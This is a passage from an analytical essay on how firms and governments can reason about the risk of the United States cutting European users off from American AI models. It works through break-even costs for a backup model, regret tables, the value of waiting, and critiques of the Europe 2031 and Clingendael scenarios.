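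Detail makes this mistake easier to make. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, although a suspension with an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

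The multiplied probability is only as accurate as the conditional probabilities behind it. Steps with a common cause tend to happen together. If a serious flaw were found, and it alarmed officials enough to make each later step 90 percent likely, the whole scenario would have a 51 percent chance.

The opposite error is to assume that an outcome is only as likely as one story that leads to it. The Dublin firm could also lose access to its model because the developer withdrew it, because the European Commission intervened, or because of a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. If four independent causes each have a 5 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 19 percent. An analyst should therefore use the detailed story to work out what a cut-off would be like and estimate the chance of a cut-off separately.

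### Wording that can survive a change of rule

The claim "European companies will lose the best American models in 2027" leaves out the rule, the decision-maker and the chance of being wrong. A conditional version would be: "If Commerce again requires a license for all foreign persons, and the developer cannot tell them apart from Americans, European companies would probably lose the model within a day. In June 2026 access returned after 18 days, but that is only one case. We put the chance of such an order in 2027 at about 10 percent."

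The longer version is harder to quote, but most of it remains useful after part of it stops being true. If the developer introduces nationality checks, for example, the reader knows which clause no longer applies.

Dates belong in the sentence too. In early November 2026 it was correct to write that the United States controlled the export of certain closed-model weights, at least on paper, but within two weeks that had become wrong. Adding "under the regulations in force on 1 November 2026" would have kept the sentence true.

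### Is a backup worth $20,000?

Suppose the Dublin firm loses $10,000 for every day without its model. It can pay $20,000 for a tested backup, a second model from another supplier on which staff have already run the service for a day. Without the backup, an 18-day cut-off would cost $180,000. We assume for now that the backup would prevent the whole loss.

The backup is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off is above $20,000 / $180,000, or about 11 percent. If the $20,000 pays for a year of readiness, this is an annual chance, or an average of one such cut-off every eight or nine years.

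The analyst does not have to know the probability to use this result, only whether it is above or below 11 percent. But the threshold depends on two other guesses, the length of the cut-off and the daily loss:

| Daily loss | 3-day cut-off | 18-day cut-off | 90-day cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Never worth it | 56% | 11% |
| $10,000 | 67% | 11% | 2% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 2% | 0.4% |

Doubling either the length of the order or the daily loss halves the threshold, so the two matter equally in the formula. The firm can learn its daily loss by switching the model off for an afternoon and counting the unanswered customers. But it can't test how long officials would keep an order in force, and past restrictions have lasted from less than two weeks to more than nine months, so the duration assumption needs more work.

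The calculation should also use the average duration of a cut-off, not the typical one. If a cut-off had an 80 percent chance of lasting 10 days and a 20 percent chance of lasting 200, the average would be 48 days. Using 10 days, the firm would buy the backup only if the chance of a cut-off were above 20 percent. Using 48 days, it would buy if the chance were above about 4 percent.

Two corrections, however, raise the threshold. First, a firm without a backup would try to improvise a replacement rather than sit idle for 200 days. If it could do so in 15 days, its loss would stop at $150,000, and the threshold for any longer cut-off would be 13 percent. Second, a backup rarely works as well as the original. If it prevents only 70 percent of the loss, the threshold for an 18-day cut-off rises from 11 to 16 percent.

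The count of past suspensions alone cannot settle the matter. One suspension in an assumed ten frontier releases gave an interval of 2 to 41 percent for the chance of suspension per release. For a firm that adopts one release a year, all the thresholds between 11 and 16 percent lie inside that interval. If the firm thinks a 90-day cut-off is the realistic case and that it could not improvise, its threshold is near the bottom of the interval, and it should probably buy.

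The choice of backup matters as much as the price. A second American closed model would have worked in June, because OpenAI's models stayed online, but an order covering several developers would cut off access to it too. An open-weight model on the firm's own servers would keep running, although the firm's lawyers may object if the developer is Chinese.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

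Sometimes decision-makers cannot agree even on whether the chance is above the threshold. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, developed a method for such cases. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommend examining a very large range of plausible futures and choosing near-term actions that do acceptably well across them. The principles in Lempert (2015) also include looking for robust strategies rather than optimal ones and adapting the strategy as new information arrives.

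An optimal strategy is the best one if the forecast is right, while a robust strategy avoids large regret if the forecast is wrong. Regret here means how much worse a choice turns out in a given future than the best choice would have.

The Dublin firm has three options. It can do nothing, buy the backup, or leave American closed models altogether, which would cost it $120,000 a year in worse service. Assume that the backup saves 70 percent of any loss, and that a period with approved users only would cost the firm $2,000 a day for 60 days. In a long cut-off, losses of $10,000 a day would also stop after 60 days, because by then the firm would have moved to another model. The costs, in thousands of dollars, are:

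| Choice | Open access | Approved users only | 18-day cut-off | Long cut-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 120 | 180 | 600 | 480 |
| Tested backup | 20 | 56 | 74 | 200 | 80 |
| Leave American models | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Doing nothing is cheapest if access stays open, and leaving American models is cheapest in a long cut-off. The backup has the smallest maximum regret, since it would cost at most $80,000 more than whichever option turned out to be cheapest. A firm that cannot agree on probabilities therefore has a reason to buy it. If the only possibilities were open access and a long cut-off, leaving would beat the backup only if the chance of a long cut-off were above 56 percent.

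Few British companies have gone that far. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43 percent of UK organizations said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty concerns when they decided where to run AI. That is sensible in the invented case, because leaving costs the firm six times as much as preparing.

Governments and think tanks test policies in a similar way. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five scenarios for testing their plans. *AI Preparedness*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, is a fuller example. Its researchers rated more than 40 policies for urgency, feasibility and performance in five futures, from a plateau in AI progress to systems that automate their own improvement. They kept 20 and flagged options for which at least three evaluators saw serious drawbacks in some future.

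The ratings in such an exercise are still judgments, and the answer depends on which futures the planners include. If the Dublin firm omitted the long cut-off from its table, the case for leaving American models would look much weaker. Adding a cut-off that also covered the backup would shrink the backup's advantage.

### When it pays to wait

A company may also be able to postpone the decision until the rule is clearer. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) treats the ability to wait as an option with a value of its own.

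In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600, which the owner cannot recover, and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $773 in today's money. The owner gives up a year of sales but avoids being stuck with a factory that loses money.

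A rule can take the place of the price. Suppose a data center operator can spend $300,000 on a system to trace its customers, as the remote-access rule effectively requires. If the rule survives, the system preserves $600,000 of business. If officials withdraw the rule, the money is wasted. If the rule has a two in three chance of surviving, spending now has an expected gain of $100,000. If the operator could wait for the decision at no cost, it would spend only if the rule survived, and its expected gain would be $200,000.

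If the rule survives, an operator that waited may lose some business, and waiting is the better choice only if that loss is under $150,000. An operator that already serves Chinese companies on a large scale needs a license by 17 February. If it waits until March to see whether officials change their minds, it may lose much more than that, so it should probably start now. An operator that is only considering such customers can wait.

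Waiting helps only if the news arrives in time to act on it. The end of a truce or a comment period gives companies a date to wait for. An order like the one in June becomes public only when access is cut off, so the Dublin firm gains little by postponing its backup until the danger is clearer.

When many companies wait at once, a threat can reduce trade even if nobody carries it out. Until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, Chinese exporters risked losing their normal US tariff rates, which came up for renewal each year. The United States never withdrew them, but companies had to consider the possibility before spending money to enter the American market. In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017), Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimate that removing this threat accounts for more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005.

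Commerce's right to reimpose the June order could have a similar effect on foreign customers of American models. The effect is likely to be weaker, because a customer can subscribe for a month and risk little. It would be stronger for a hospital or a bank that has to rebuild its systems around one supplier.

### Europe 2031: rationing by country

Several writers had imagined an American cut-off before it happened. *What If the US Cuts Off Tech to Europe?* (Sukhareva, 2026) set its cut-off in 2027. But Marc Warner, who runs the AI company Faculty, told Fortune in June that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that the United States could cut off access.

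The best-known of these scenarios, *Europe 2031* by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, appeared days before the June order. It follows a French official in Brussels and a German company founder in California. These two characters are fictional, but the other events are real up to June 2026, and the text marks where speculation begins.

The scenario's access rule comes in April 2029. Computing power is so scarce that American labs are already rationing their best models, and Washington adopts a "Frontier Inference Services Rule" (inference means running a finished model). Close allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands keep unrestricted access. China, Russia and Iran get none. Most of Europe falls into a middle tier of about 100 countries, which together may receive no more than 25 percent of any provider's frontier inference. Europeans alone were using nearly that much, so their share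 falls by about half. The labs object only in private, because they can sell the capacity to Americans or use it for their own research, and they need the government's goodwill.

*Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026) presents the June order as an event that the scenario had projected for 2029. That is broadly right, since Europeans did lose American models by government order. But the invented rule is published, spares close allies, limits how much customers can use, and stays in force. The real order was a letter to one company that also shut out allies and lasted 18 days. The Oxford Internet Institute, which also compares the two, points to reporting that officials restricted foreign nationals because it was a quick legal way to force a broader pause, and that Europe was not simply the target. The order is strong evidence that Washington can cut Europe off overnight, but weak evidence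 that it would ration Europe's access for years.

Some later events support the scenario and others weaken it. Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips that the November rule blocks, and the labs in the scenario accept rationing for much the same reason. But BIS removed the three-tier chip system that the invented rule resembles. That system had put France and Germany in its most favored group, so the scenario also assumes that relations with Europe get much worse.

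Washington is also trying to sell more AI abroad. In August, GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) described the export program as still in its inception phase, a year after its announcement. The Commerce Department approved 33 consortia in November. Officials who want the world to run on American AI have a reason not to restrict access to it, although the June order shows they can set this aim aside.

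The scenario also depends on the United States and China banning the publication of frontier model weights in 2027, since otherwise Europeans could turn to open models. So far American policy has moved the other way. BIS deleted its control on closed weights and, judging by leaks, the White House review exempts open models. A frightening cyberattack with an open model could reverse this, as it does in the story.

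Europe 2031 (2026) says that its story "is not meant to be a prediction" and that the exact dates are not the point. That is a fair defense for a warning to politicians, but the date matters a great deal to a company. One that had believed the scenario and planned a backup for 2029 would have had none in June 2026.

### Clingendael: an ultimatum to the EU

The Dutch research institute Clingendael published its scenarios in *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* on 3 November 2025. The appendix, *Scenarios for the Next Three to Five Years*, explains how the researchers built them. They crossed two fundamental uncertainties to get four possible worlds. At a workshop in May 2025, experts from government, think tanks and the AI sector discussed what each world would mean for national security. The researchers added the availability of open-source models as a further dimension and wrote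 up the three worlds that differed most from the present.

In Clingendael's *Plausible Tomorrow 3*, President Trump threatens in late 2025 to cut off the EU's access to American AI products unless it stops allowing Chinese technology and drops most of its AI regulation. The EU feels it has no choice and complies. By 2029 it depends wholly on American systems, while Russia depends on Chinese ones, and Beijing uses software updates to take control of Russian industry.

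This scenario was set in late 2025 and published only weeks earlier, so it had almost no time to come true. No such ultimatum is on record. The cut-off that did happen followed a security finding, and officials asked Europe for nothing in return for ending it. The EU kept its AI Act but postponed some duties, and its power to restrict models began in August 2026.

Clingendael's assumption about open models is also out of date. In its scenario, open models are easy to get but far inferior to closed ones, so Europe has no good alternative. Kimi K3's coding results in July 2026 show that a European company that lost its American model would have a better alternative than the scenario assumes, at least for coding.

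In the scenario, the American president gets what he wants by threatening a cut-off, without having to carry it out. This part is worth keeping after the scenario's date has passed. Branches for open access, approved users and cut-off would all miss it, because companies keep their access throughout while their government makes concessions in return. A ministry using these three branches should add a fourth for a threatened cut-off.

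### False precision

Nobody can measure the chance that one official will write a letter after a phone call. A figure such as 10 percent can look like a measurement, and people who repeat it tend to leave out the explanation. Lempert (2019) supports this objection from within the field, warning in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world.

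But a firm that refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to buy the backup. If the backup would work and the firm declines to pay $20,000 to protect against a possible $180,000 loss, it is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 11 percent. Writing the threshold down lets others judge whether the chance is that low. Lempert's method also works back from the decision to the assumptions, testing a plan against many futures to find the ones in which it fails.

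The objection is right about how to present the numbers. An analyst should give a range, round it, and list the cases behind it. The Dublin firm's estimate is between 5 and 20 percent, which cannot settle whether the probability is above or below the 11 percent threshold. The decision then depends on things the firm can find out, such as the daily loss and how quickly staff could improvise.

### Scenarios that change the policy they describe

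*Europe 2031* openly aims to shake the continent into action, and it may have succeeded. The critic Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, reports from closed-door meetings that within weeks the elite debate had moved from achieving European sovereignty to getting American frontier models, whatever it took. This is one participant's impression, and the June order came at almost the same time. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), politicians from Gabriel Attal in France to Geert Wilders in the Netherlands had amplified calls for AI sovereignty within a week of the order. In October, Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, still treated the brief shutoff as a cause of Europe's desire for its own AI. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from the scenario and how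 much from the order and shutoff.

A scenario is not flawed just because it is influential, since a warning is useless if it changes nothing. Frederike's stronger complaint is that the scenario is one-sided. It shows in detail what happens if Europe fails to act on a real danger, but leaves out what happens if Europe acts and the danger never comes. She lists several assumptions that must all hold, including that AI spreads through the economy within years and that the leading models keep a lasting advantage over the rest. Here too, the chances of each assumption holding have to be multiplied, although Europe could suffer from a cut-off even if some of them failed.

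Analysts should test a scenario's recommendations in its other branches. One recommendation is for Europe to host 15 percent of the world's AI computing power by 2031, partly by working with American companies in exchange for guaranteed access. By Frederike's calculation, that means going from about 2 gigawatts to 55, which would use more electricity in a year than Germany did in 2024. If open models stay good enough and no rationing comes, Europe will have spent heavily on capacity it may not need. If rationing does come, Washington may break the guarantee because computing power would be scarce. The plan pays off fully only if access is both valuable and secure. A tested backup costs a company little in any branch, so the company needs much less confidence in the scenario to justify one.

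A scenario can also look wrong because people acted on its warning. If European governments win firm promises from Washington and no rationing follows in 2029, critics will call the scenario alarmist and its authors will say it worked. Its authors could make that dispute easier to settle by listing now the signs they expect to see in 2027 and 2028 if Europe does nothing, and the signs that would show the warning was unnecessary.
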